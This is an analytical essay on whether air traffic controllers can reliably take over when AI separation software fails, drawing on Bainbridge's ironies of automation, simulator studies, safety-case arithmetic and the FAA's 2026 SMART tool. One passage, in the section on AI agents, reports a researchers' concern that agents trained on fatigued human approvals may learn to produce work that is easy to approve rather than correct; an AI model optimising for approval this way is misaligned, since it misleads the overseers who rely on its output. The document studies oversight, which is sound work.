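# Whether human fallback is a credible safety layer for AI-supervised systems: the evidence from air traffic control

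## How air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, and where a human fallback would sit

Air traffic control directs aircraft from the ground so that they do not collide. People still do its central task, which is keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. If an AI did this task from moment to moment while a controller watched, could the controller keep the aircraft apart when the AI failed?

The controller in that position is a human fallback, a person expected to take over a task when the automation doing it fails or reaches its limits. Plans for AI in other high-stakes work also depend on a human fallback, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Air traffic control has more evidence on this arrangement than most fields because researchers there have studied it for decades. Its controllers are also selected, licensed and trained for emergencies. If they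 cannot reliably recover from a failure of the automation, less prepared overseers elsewhere will probably do worse. Any success they have may not carry over to fields that lack the advantages behind it.

### Sectors, separation and conflicts

Control centres divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with a floor, a ceiling and sides. An en-route sector covers the cruising part of a flight, between the climb from one airport and the descent to the next. One controller, often with an assistant, is responsible for all the aircraft in the sector. When an aircraft nears the boundary, the controller hands it to the neighbouring sector and tells the pilot to change radio frequency.

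*Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013), a NASA simulation study, describes the controller's job as highly labour-intensive. The controller scans the display aircraft by aircraft, looks for pairs that may come too close, works out a remedy mentally and gives the instruction by radio. Between these tasks, the controller handles new arrivals checking in, handovers, and pilots' requests to climb or descend out of turbulence. The study put the normal load of a high-altitude US sector at roughly 13 to 17 aircraft at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, sets an alert threshold for the number of aircraft in each sector, reasoning that a person can keep track of only so many.

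Controllers must keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, called the separation minimum. En route, it is usually five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically (2,000 feet at the highest cruising levels). Near airports, where radar positions are more precise and speeds are lower, three nautical miles is common. Two aircraft need only one of these distances, so one may cross directly over the other if the height between them is sufficient. A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum if neither aircraft changes course, height or speed. An actual breach is called a loss of separation, and it usually does not end in a collision.

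Two jets at 35,000 feet might be on crossing tracks, each flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute, when a controller sees that they will pass two miles apart. If one of them turns ten degrees four minutes before the crossing point, it will be more than five miles off its old track by the time it gets there. With only one minute left, moving it five miles takes a turn of nearly forty degrees, even ignoring the time the aircraft needs to bank. Much of a controller's skill therefore lies in seeing conflicts while a small turn can still resolve them. A person who takes over from failed automation may meet the same conflict several minutes later.

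### The layers of protection

Separation by the controller is one of several protections that apply in turn as a possible collision gets closer. First, hours or days ahead, traffic managers adjust departure times and routes so that no sector receives more aircraft than its controller can handle. The controller then deals with individual conflicts, generally some minutes before the aircraft would lose separation.

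If the controller misses a conflict, the short-term conflict alert should catch it. This ground software follows radar tracks and warns the controller, typically two minutes or less ahead, that two aircraft are about to come too close. The alert works only if the controller notices it, understands it and gets an instruction to a pilot in time. A March 2026 draft in the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026) provides for a task force to identify improvements to the alert.

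TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board aircraft, works independently of the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, at cruising heights, issues an instruction to climb or descend about 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it.

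If TCAS fails, only chance keeps the aircraft from colliding. Most pairs that lose separation still miss each other, because aircraft are small compared with the distances that the rules protect. Nobody can design or improve that protection, and it is weakest where traffic is dense. The designed layers also protect aircraft less well in some situations than in others. In January 2025 a regional airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and 67 people died (Michigan Public, *'We can do better,' FAA head says*, 2026). TCAS gives no climb or descend commands within about 1,000 feet of the ground, and the two aircraft collided below that height.

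### Three ways to divide the work

An AI tool could enter the controller's layer on quite different terms. The two crossing jets show how much depends on the terms.

In an advisory arrangement, the software flags a conflict and may propose a turn, but the controller decides what to do and instructs the aircraft. If the software misses the conflict, the controller is still scanning the traffic and may well find it, although people tend to check advice less after it has been good for a long time.

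In a veto arrangement, the software sends the turn to the aircraft at a set time unless the controller objects. To object for good reason, the controller has to examine the plan before then, and in heavy traffic there may be many to examine.

In a human fallback arrangement, strictly defined, the software finds the conflict, chooses the turn and sends it, and the controller steps in only when the software fails. By then, the controller has not been solving conflicts for the past hour and may not have looked at either aircraft. The software may report that it cannot resolve the conflict, or it may fail silently, in which case the controller must first discover that they need to act. The short-term conflict alert, built to remind a controller who was already working the traffic, would now have to alert one who was not.

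Real designs combine the arrangements these terms describe. In August 2012, Cabrall and colleagues tested a prototype of automated separation assurance, which is software that finds and resolves conflicts without waiting for a controller. It could show a conflict up to ten minutes before the loss of separation but could not send a routine solution until eight minutes remained, so the controller had two minutes to review a conflict found at ten minutes and step in. The controller could also veto the software's conflict solutions for a chosen aircraft by typing a command, which blocked them until the same controller lifted the block or handed the aircraft on.

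The software could also impose no more than about 90 seconds of delay, 60 degrees of turn, 2,200 feet of height change or 200 knots of speed change on an aircraft. When a solution would have exceeded these limits, the software passed the conflict to the controller and marked it in yellow on the display. This is the mildest form of fallback, because the software detected that it had reached a limit and identified the two aircraft involved. If a conflict was still unresolved three minutes out, a separate function could propose a change of heading, then send it directly once two minutes remained.

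The prototype kept aircraft safely apart in traffic about twice as dense as in sectors at the time, with peaks of well over 30 aircraft in a sector. Some controllers intervened a lot, while others mostly let the software work. The trial was small, with five people controlling traffic in six 40-minute runs after one day of training on the new tools. It tested whether the division of labour worked, not whether a controller could keep the aircraft apart if the software stopped.

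Separation was to be automated so that a sector could hold more aircraft than one person can track. A sector that does so has more traffic than its human fallback could manage, even when fully engaged. American planners had seen this difficulty. According to Cabrall and colleagues' summary of the official plans for the future system, reliance on automation was to come with modes that did not depend fully on humans as backup. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that automation tends to make the backup's job harder, and the doubling of traffic adds to that problem.

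### What the FAA introduced in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began limited use of an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The first airports were Baltimore/Washington, Dulles and Reagan National, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (2026), and the agency plans to extend it nationwide. Air Space Intelligence is building the tool under a 12-year contract, which Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) puts at $875 million. The contract also covers a new data system for the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia.

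SMART works in the planning layer. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed what the airspace can handle. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reported for the aviation site AVweb that FAA staff can then consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance. The tool is advisory. It does not control aircraft, and agency staff must review its recommendations. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, wrote that control towers were already using it, but the New York Times account that Klawans quotes describes indirect use, in which officials at the Command Center pass the recommendations on to towers and other facilities, where controllers can heed or ignore them.

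In a fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA promises to identify potential "conflicts" before they occur. In context, the word mostly refers to incompatible plans, such as schedules that exceed an airport's capacity, and not to the conflicts between aircraft that a sector controller resolves. A tool that looks hours ahead could hardly find those, because a jet that leaves one minute later than forecast is eight miles from its predicted position at cruising speed, already more than the separation minimum. The fact sheet calls SMART a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated.

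Officials repeated that assurance throughout the year. Few people outside the FAA knew of the programme until the trade publication The Air Current revealed it in April, according to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*. The assurances were partly a response to the alarm that followed. A few days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would give controllers information and would be "a slow roll into the airspace", as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026). AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, as saying more bluntly, "Humans will separate airplanes." He also welcomed the idea of a system that helps to manage the airspace before the day begins. These commitments are clear about the present tool but less so about its successors, since Ryan describes the supporting role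 as AI's initial use.

Only some of the critics' worries concern human control. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reported for NPR the complaint that the project would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems. The radio station WFMD raised the possibility of confident but wrong outputs. It also pointed to the FAA's last major overhaul, NextGen, which cost about $36 billion and, according to federal watchdogs, delivered some 16 percent of the expected benefits. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was sceptical of the rollout at the Washington airports. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries.

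WFMD also raises the objection most relevant to fallback, that AI scheduling could shape decisions even if people formally make them. This seems right, within limits. A bad forecast that reviewers accept could send too many aircraft into a sector, or hold flights on the ground for no reason. Too many aircraft would make the controller's work harder, but the controller could refuse to accept more. Because the controller would be separating the traffic throughout, with a current picture of it, nobody would have to take over a task that software had been doing.

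So SMART will yield little evidence about fallback, however well it performs. In late 2026, American controllers still separate aircraft themselves, with software that warns and suggests, while research agents built to do the separating, such as Mallard, work on simulated traffic. Most evidence about controllers as a fallback for automated separation therefore comes from simulators, where researchers can make the automation fail on purpose and time the controllers' response. Real outages of radar, radio and flight-data systems provide some evidence too, but the controllers in those cases had been separating the traffic themselves until the failure, so they began with an up-to-date understanding of it that a controller who had only been watching might not have.

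## Bainbridge's argument that automation makes the backup role harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, published in the control-engineering journal *Automatica*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where a computer controls the process and operators remain to handle abnormal conditions. She argued that automating a plant may expand the problems with human operators that engineers expected it to eliminate, and she called such reversals ironies.

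Investigators found that operators' errors helped to cause the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Managers, designers and regulators then called for removing people from such systems, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). Strauch, who worked for the US accident investigation agency, counts Bainbridge among the first to explain why removing people could make matters worse.

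### From leftover tasks to an impossible one

Bainbridge begins with the designer, who may consider operators unreliable and so automate as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which cause problems once the plant is running. They also leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate, which amounts to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Designers don't choose these tasks to suit human strengths, and they may give little thought to helping the operator do them.

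Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the computer was given the job for deciding faster than a person and taking more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge asked how someone whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions could tell which ones to accept. She concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

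Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a novice. If the process starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell a fault in the plant from a misjudged correction.

Operators' knowledge also fades when they do not use it. It develops only through use and feedback, which classroom teaching does not provide. The first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would not have that experience.

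The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which later researchers called situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and to work out what would happen next and what they might do about it. A person who has to take over suddenly does not have 15 minutes to prepare, during which a jet flying at 480 knots would cover 120 nautical miles.

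Finally, a takeover usually means that something is wrong, so the usual actions may not work. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has probably made them less skilled, and the failure gives them more to do. Bainbridge summed this up as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control can do.

### What follows from logic and what needs evidence

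Part of Bainbridge's argument rests on reasoning alone, without experiments. If designers cannot foresee everything, and a person must handle whatever the automation cannot, that person will face the situations nobody foresaw. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a backhoe, which no reliability analyst would have predicted. Someone who takes over only after failures also always does so in abnormal conditions, and gets no practice while the automation works. This reasoning applies to controllers as well as plant operators, but it shows only that the job is hard and doesn't establish that people fail at it.

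Whether human backups fail depends on how often they miss rare failures, how fast their skills fade, and how long they need to regain awareness of the situation. These are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between jobs. The National Research Council listed spotting unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' weaknesses. It had little doubt that unused skills decay, but said that how much they decay in controllers was not well known. It also did not consider a loss of situation awareness "a foregone conclusion", because automation can present information more clearly or free up attention.

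Bainbridge's "impossible task" depends partly on the assumption that checking a decision is about as hard as making it. In air traffic control, checking can be much easier. A controller can see whether a turn will keep two jets five miles apart without following the software's reasoning. But a turn that resolves one conflict may create another, and the number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict rises from 105 with 15 aircraft to 435 with 30. Checking is therefore much less feasible for a whole sector, at the traffic levels that automated separation assurance was meant to allow, than for a single conflict.

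### The remedies and their difficulties

Because people miss rare events, Bainbridge wanted audible alarms and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms". She warned that an alarm can fail unnoticed and that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Operators can also misunderstand a working alarm. Strauch describes a pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010. Alarms reached the control centre almost at once, but for over 17 hours the operators blamed them on a gap in the flow inside the pipe. They started the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, and this pushed more oil out through the rupture.

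Bainbridge saw problems with displays that show operators the values a process should have. Operators will not keep watching a screen for a failure they do not expect, and a computer that can calculate the right values could do the monitoring itself. The screens may also fail in an emergency, so she favoured directly wired displays for the most important information. She also wondered whether operators would learn less from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

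Bainbridge also wanted automation to "fail obviously", because a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) gives the example of a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the imbalance until it reached its limit. The crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

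Operators could preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Bainbridge expected some managers to find this laughable, in which case they would have to pay for simulators. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she recommended teaching general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of failures.

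Bainbridge advised automatically stopping any process that is cheap and simple to stop. Air traffic control cannot do this, and she gave "an aircraft in the air" as an example of something that has to be stabilised instead. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

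She also considered leaving the person in control, with a computer to advise and help. This avoids a sudden takeover, but people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's reasoning to the standard remedies of training, procedures and design. They argue that these remedies start from an imagined version of the work, which always differs from the real work, and that people make up the difference by improvising. Remedies that suppress improvisation can therefore remove the ability that a fallback most needs. This counts against training controllers only on a fixed list of failures.

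### Objections

Bainbridge wrote about process industries, with some examples from flight decks, and not all of her argument transfers to air traffic control. Controllers do not steer aircraft, so her point about fine manual control hardly applies to them. Her points about knowledge and keeping a current picture of the situation apply, and controllers cannot stop the traffic while they catch up. The National Research Council added that automation may lengthen the time a controller needs to recover from a failure, while the denser traffic it permits shortens the time available. The council presented this as a plausible hypothesis, not a measurement.

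A challenge also comes from process control itself. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported on licensed nuclear crews who carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness, and the expected harm to their handling of failures did not appear.

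Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that a plant valve had failed in the experiment, but the automation guiding the crews had kept working. The awareness test covered which readings mattered, not their current values. Wickens and colleagues had earlier combined 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. They conceded that those studies included few real operators in complex settings. The nuclear result is good evidence that working automation can help people manage a fault elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about a controller whose separation software has stopped.

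Aviation's safety record is a more familiar objection. Norman acknowledged that accident rates had fallen as cockpits became automated, and that people usually credited the automation. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what happens when automation fails. If failures become rare enough, total accidents can fall even though people recover from each failure less well. Airline pilots also fly part of most flights by hand and train regularly in simulators, much as Bainbridge recommended. The record therefore shows that automation and trained pilots can be very safe together, but not how well someone would take over after only monitoring the automation.

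The accidents her supporters often cite are also limited evidence. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study that found 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. Successful takeovers seldom lead to an investigation, so a list of accidents cannot show how often takeovers fail.

Norman accepted most of Bainbridge's observations but blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. A human co-pilot who had to keep correcting the aircraft's balance would probably mention it, whereas the autopilot corrected it silently. People can also lose track of what is happening when no automation is involved. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other pilot took between 30 seconds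 and four minutes to realise what was wrong and correct it.

This puts some of the blame on automation's failure to explain what it is doing, rather than on automation itself. It is still hardly reassuring about human fallback, because these were trained pilots sitting at the controls, and some needed minutes. Automation that explained what it was doing would help a controller notice trouble and maintain a mental picture of the traffic, but it would not give the controller any practice at resolving conflicts.

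Bainbridge's argument applies until automation is good enough to do without the person. As automation improves, the person sees fewer failures, gets less practice and has more reason to trust it, so takeovers become rarer and may become harder. Norman thought the automation of the time was "not powerful enough", and said that equipment able to handle every situation would need no operator. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he called automation most dangerous when it was "mostly there". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

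### The argument applied to AI agents

Recent writers have applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), from the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely.

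They also identify a problem that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents whose work is easy to approve, whether or not it is right. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. Much of their other evidence comes from users' accounts and from studies of writing or critical thinking, not from people taking over a failing system.

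Several of their remedies resemble Bainbridge's, including regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid this problem if they are rare and reviewers know about them, but then they do less to keep reviewers alert.

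*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, describes people who remain accountable for results but no longer have the hands-on experience to deal with a critical failure. It adds that agents are likely to take over the tasks beginners learn from. Bainbridge had the same concern about the operators who would follow the first generation. Today's controllers all learned by separating traffic themselves, so a test of how well they take over from automation cannot show how well successors without that experience would do.

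## When a backup person counts as a safety layer

A controller who takes over from failed automation reduces the risk of collision only if they have time to make the traffic safe before aircraft come too close and can cope in the particular circumstances in which the automation fails. A backup that tends to fail along with the automation therefore adds little safety. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that either condition is met. Checking them for a given system takes numbers, which aviation safety engineers have tried for years to produce for people as well as for machines.

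### The time margin

Recovery time is the time a person needs to notice a failure, understand it and make the situation safe. Available time is the time between the failure and the harm it would cause if nobody acted. In its model of failure recovery, the National Research Council hypothesized that automation lengthens recovery time and shortens available time.

The model is a diagram of influences that starts with new automation and the capacity it adds. Higher capacity often puts aircraft closer together, but automation that thins out local bunches can raise capacity without raising density. Traffic probably also becomes more complex as aircraft leave the standard routes for paths that suit each flight. When aircraft are closely spaced, the controller has less time and fewer safe instructions to choose from, and in the extreme case no safe instruction is left.

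Recovery takes longer because dense, complex traffic is harder to follow and unused skills fade. The council sketched both times as curves against the level of automation and argued that safety depends on the margin between them. It also said that software that predicts flight paths might make controllers better at solving conflicts overall, even if it weakened their ability to project those paths mentally. In *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, Shorrock and Straeter (2004) also expected the margin to shrink. They wrote for EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body for European air traffic management, and drew on published research and interviews with thirty air traffic staff. They did not measure the margin itself.

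Suppose automated separation assurance fails silently when two jets at the same height are 64 nautical miles apart and flying straight towards each other at 480 knots each. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they would breach a five-mile minimum after about 221 seconds and collide 19 seconds later.

*A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* divides the reaction to a conflict into the controller's time to give an instruction, the pilot's time to begin the manoeuvre and the time to complete it. The instruction and the pilot's readback might take ten seconds. The pilot then needs perhaps five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, which is what TCAS procedures expect according to Consiglio and Wilson, although pilots may respond more slowly to an ordinary radio instruction than to a cockpit alarm. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet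 a minute then takes 40 seconds to get 1,000 feet below the other.

The controller also has to decide what to do. In a simulation of software that proposed solutions to conflicts, controllers took 18 seconds on average to notice a proposal, read it and judge it acceptable. Deciding would probably take longer after a software failure, because the controller would have no proposal to read.

These steps take 73 seconds in total, which leaves the controller 148 seconds to notice that the software has stopped and find the two aircraft. That may be plenty for someone who is already looking at the right part of the display. A controller who waits for the short-term conflict alert has much less time. If the alert sounds two minutes before the breach, the controller has 47 seconds to spare. If it sounds one minute before, the aircraft lose separation, and the descending jet reaches 1,000 feet of vertical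 separation only about six seconds before the two would have met. By then TCAS should have issued its own instructions.

Distance alone would not show how tight this is. Two jets ten miles apart will breach the minimum in 19 seconds if they are flying head-on, but never if they stay on the same track at the same speed. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the trade body for air traffic service providers, recommends measuring time to conflict, which can reveal risky encounters even when the aircraft comply with the rules. This measure would suit human fallback well, because a sector could go for years without a loss of separation and still leave its controller no time to recover from a software failure.

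Average times also obscure the slowest responses, which matter most. The National Research Council warned policy makers that median response times can have very different implications from the longest ones. Suppose the median recovery takes 90 seconds but one in ten takes more than four minutes. In the head-on example, a controller who took the median time would have over two minutes to spare, but at least one in ten recoveries would come too late. The council also wanted research on how to apply simulator results to real operations, because people in an experiment know that something improbable may be about to happen.

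### What denser traffic does to the margin

The example had only one pair of aircraft. A sector with *n* aircraft contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 18 aircraft make 153 pairs and 36 make 630.

Most pairs never come near each other, and controllers don't check them one by one. But if the pattern of traffic stays the same, the number of real conflicts should grow about as fast as the number of pairs. If one pair in 75 needs action when the software fails, there will be about two conflicts among 18 aircraft and eight among 36. At 28 seconds each for deciding and talking on the radio, two conflicts take the controller about a minute and eight take 3 minutes 44 seconds. If all eight were as urgent as the head-on pair, they would use up the 221 seconds available, leaving no time to notice the failure or for the last aircraft to move. This overstates the difficulty, because real conflicts differ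 in urgency and a good controller takes the worst first. Even so, a test with one conflict in light traffic is weak evidence of how well a controller could take over a sector where automation has allowed much heavier traffic.

Under the EUROCONTROL specification quoted in *Operational Safety Assessment Final Report* (Damidau, Save and colleagues, 2010), the short-term conflict alert's "presence is ignored when calculating capacity". Planners may not assign a sector extra aircraft on the assumption that the alert will catch the controller's mistakes. If they applied the same rule to a human fallback, they would have to show that the software could handle the extra traffic safely without the human.

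### Failures that affect both layers

Having enough time is no use if the failure also disables the person. The chance that a conflict gets past both the automation and the controller is

P(automation fails) × P(person does not recover, given that failure).

Multiplying this by the number of conflicts in a year gives the expected number of losses of separation. To get the accident rate, that number is multiplied by the chance that neither TCAS nor luck prevents a collision, given that the first two protections have failed.

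Using the controller's ordinary failure rate as the second probability can understate the risk. Suppose the software fails to resolve one conflict in 1,000, and a controller who is actively working the traffic misses one in 100. If these failures were independent, one conflict in 100,000 would get past both. Now suppose that one software failure in ten comes from faulty radar data that also mislead the controller, making recovery impossible. The controller's failure probability, given a software failure, is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, which makes the risk about eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. If the controller has been out of the loop and misses one in five of the remaining conflicts, the risk is 28 times as high.

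*OATA Preliminary System Safety Assessment (En-Route)* (Cozon and Spouge, 2007), written for EUROCONTROL, examined a planned design for European en-route control in which the same surveillance module supplied traffic planning, the controller's display and the conflict alert. The controller would know at once if the module stopped completely, but might not notice if it gave erroneous positions, which could also disable the alert.

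Automation can also affect people's performance in subtler ways. The National Research Council pointed out that a controller who knows a component is unreliable may watch more carefully, or may become frustrated and perform worse. People also affect each other's performance, as when a trainee hesitates to question a senior colleague's mistake, so the chance that two people at a console both err is not simply the square of the chance that one does.

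A backup can be useful without being perfectly independent. A controller who recovers from nine software failures in ten cuts the risk tenfold, even if they would miss only one conflict in 100 when doing the job directly. The backup's value depends on performance after a failure, which ordinary performance may not predict.

### Better automation with a weaker backup

The two probabilities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose software fails once in 1,000 conflicts and the controller fails to recover one time in ten:

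10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.

Better software then fails once in 100,000 conflicts, but the controller, who now almost never sees a failure, does not recover half the time:

10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The total risk has fallen twentyfold, so the change is well worth making. The software became a hundred times more reliable, but the controller now stops one failure in two instead of nine in ten, so each failure is five times as likely to get past the controller. Someone who looked only at the total might credit "automation with human oversight" and mistakenly conclude that the oversight was working.

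This matters when the estimate for the software is wrong. If the new software fails once in 1,000 conflicts, like the old, the risk is 10⁻³ × 0.5, five times worse than before the upgrade. The controller was supposed to protect against that mistake. Testing could guard against it, but showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 representative conflicts without a single failure. The National Research Council stressed how hard it is to find representative cases for software, because two similar inputs can produce quite different behaviour and nobody can test every combination.

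The controller's half of the calculation is no easier to check in service. At a centre that handled 1,000 conflicts a day, the better software would fail about once every 100 days. Thirty failures would take more than eight years to accumulate, and the software, the traffic and the controllers would all have changed in that time.

### How safety cases put numbers on controllers

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. In air traffic control it often includes a numerical target, and engineers have to show how people and equipment together will meet it. They usually draw two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of separation, and works back through its causes. Engineers multiply the failure probabilities when several protections must all fail, and add them as an approximation when any one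 failure is enough. An event tree starts from a failure and works forward through the protections that might still stop it.

EUROCONTROL's newer risk model has the same structure. Kilner and Llobet Lopez (2019), in *Integrated Risk Modelling in ATM*, show a chain of barriers that runs from long-range planning through the controller, the conflict alert and TCAS to a last barrier labelled "Providence". Each human barrier needs a failure probability. Damidau and colleagues studied how the conflict alert and TCAS work together. They assumed how controllers and pilots would behave and derived numerical requirements only for the alert system.

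Human-reliability methods offer something more systematic. Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, describe one made for controllers, Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). The analyst matches a job to one of a set of general tasks, each with its own error probability. The values most relevant to a fallback differ enormously:

| Task | Estimated probability of error |
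|---|---|
| Respond to a unique, trusted alarm with sound and a visual signal | 0.0004 |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 (range 0.05 to 0.3) |
| Identify a routine conflict | 0.01 (provisional) |
| Notice an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 (range 0.2 to 0.5) |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 (range 0.09 to 0.39) |

Combining the last two rows gives a rough estimate for a silent failure. If the controller notices with probability 0.7 and then solves the conflict with probability 0.81, the controller fails about 43 percent of the time. With a trusted alarm, the figure drops to 19 percent, nearly all of it from the difficulty of the conflict. This estimate assumes that noticing late does not make the conflict harder to solve, though it surely does.

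The analyst then adjusts the starting value for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *m*, and the analyst judges how strongly it applies, as a number *s* up to 1. The starting value is multiplied by

(*m* − 1) × *s* + 1

for every condition. Take a fairly complex conflict, with a starting value of 0.01. Low vigilance at full strength multiplies it by 3. A shift from anticipating events to reacting to them has a maximum of 10, so at half strength it multiplies the result by 5.5. The estimate becomes 0.165, or about one failure in six. If the task is also unfamiliar, at full strength, another factor of 20 raises the result to 3.3, which cannot be a probability. The formula is therefore a poor guide when many conditions apply at once, as they may in a takeover.

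Gibson and Kirwan list "trust in system" and "unavailable equipment/degraded mode" among the conditions but give no multiplier for either, and assessing a human fallback would require both. They tried CARA in three safety cases, for a landing guidance system, an airport display and a low-visibility procedure. In the first, its estimates were mostly within a factor of ten of those from an older method. They presented this as agreement between the methods, not as proof that either was right. None of the three cases had a controller backing up software that separated traffic.

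### What the numbers rest on

For CARA, Gibson and Kirwan combined an existing database of human errors, published experiments on air traffic control, simulator recordings and, where necessary, expert judgement. They took the multipliers largely from other methods, some of them developed for nuclear plants. Kirwan and Gibson (2007) had acknowledged in *CARA* that air traffic management had "almost none" of the error data that other industries have. One encouraging reason is that controllers correct so many errors that the errors are hard to count.

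Cozon and Spouge relied more on real incidents. In their figures for 2005, controllers failed to identify about 0.3% of conflicts between aircraft that were following their plans. They failed to identify in time 13% of conflicts that arose unexpectedly, for instance because a pilot departed from an instruction. The failure rate was nearly fifty times as high with the same controllers and equipment, and a human fallback mostly faces unexpected conflicts.

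They also estimated what happens after the short-term conflict alert gives a timely warning. The controller fails to respond with probability 0.25, and a controller who does respond fails to restore separation in time with probability 0.13, so about 35 percent of cases end in failure. The 0.25 figure is over 600 times the CARA value for a trusted alarm. Controllers have reason to trust this alert less than CARA's ideal alarm, because it also sounds when no action is needed. The incident files also contain mostly cases that went badly, which would make controllers look worse than they are.

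Both estimates are based on very little evidence. Cozon and Spouge found three near-miss reports in which the controller had not responded and three in which the alert had come too late. They calculated the controller's failure rate by scaling the alert's failure rate, which was itself a judgement. They had no reports of failure to restore separation in time, and entered the equivalent of 0.7 of a case.

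The model does allow for failures with a common cause. Cozon and Spouge put the chance that a controller forgets a conflict they have already spotted at 0.0018, and the chance that a planned reminder tool does not help at 0.29. If these failures were independent, the chance of both would be about 0.0005, but the model uses 0.0011 because a controller who forgets the conflict may also have failed to use the tool properly. The allowance also roughly doubles the risk for two other combinations of a person and a tool. Cozon and Spouge describe their treatment of common causes as particularly uncertain.

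Cozon and Spouge also tried to represent controllers becoming less skilled and vigilant as their tools improved. They used a correlation of −0.2, based on expert judgement, meaning that if better equipment would cut errors by 10 percent with an unchanged controller, the real reduction should be at least 8 percent. In the calculation for recovery after a conflict alert, this correlation turned a 2 percent improvement by controllers into a 1 percent deterioration. They doubted that anyone could demonstrate compliance with such a limit and asked whether it was "simply a modelling assumption". The decline it allows is also far smaller than the fivefold decline in the example above. Assuming such a small decline would be reasonable for controllers who still separate traffic with better tools, but much less so for people who only watch.

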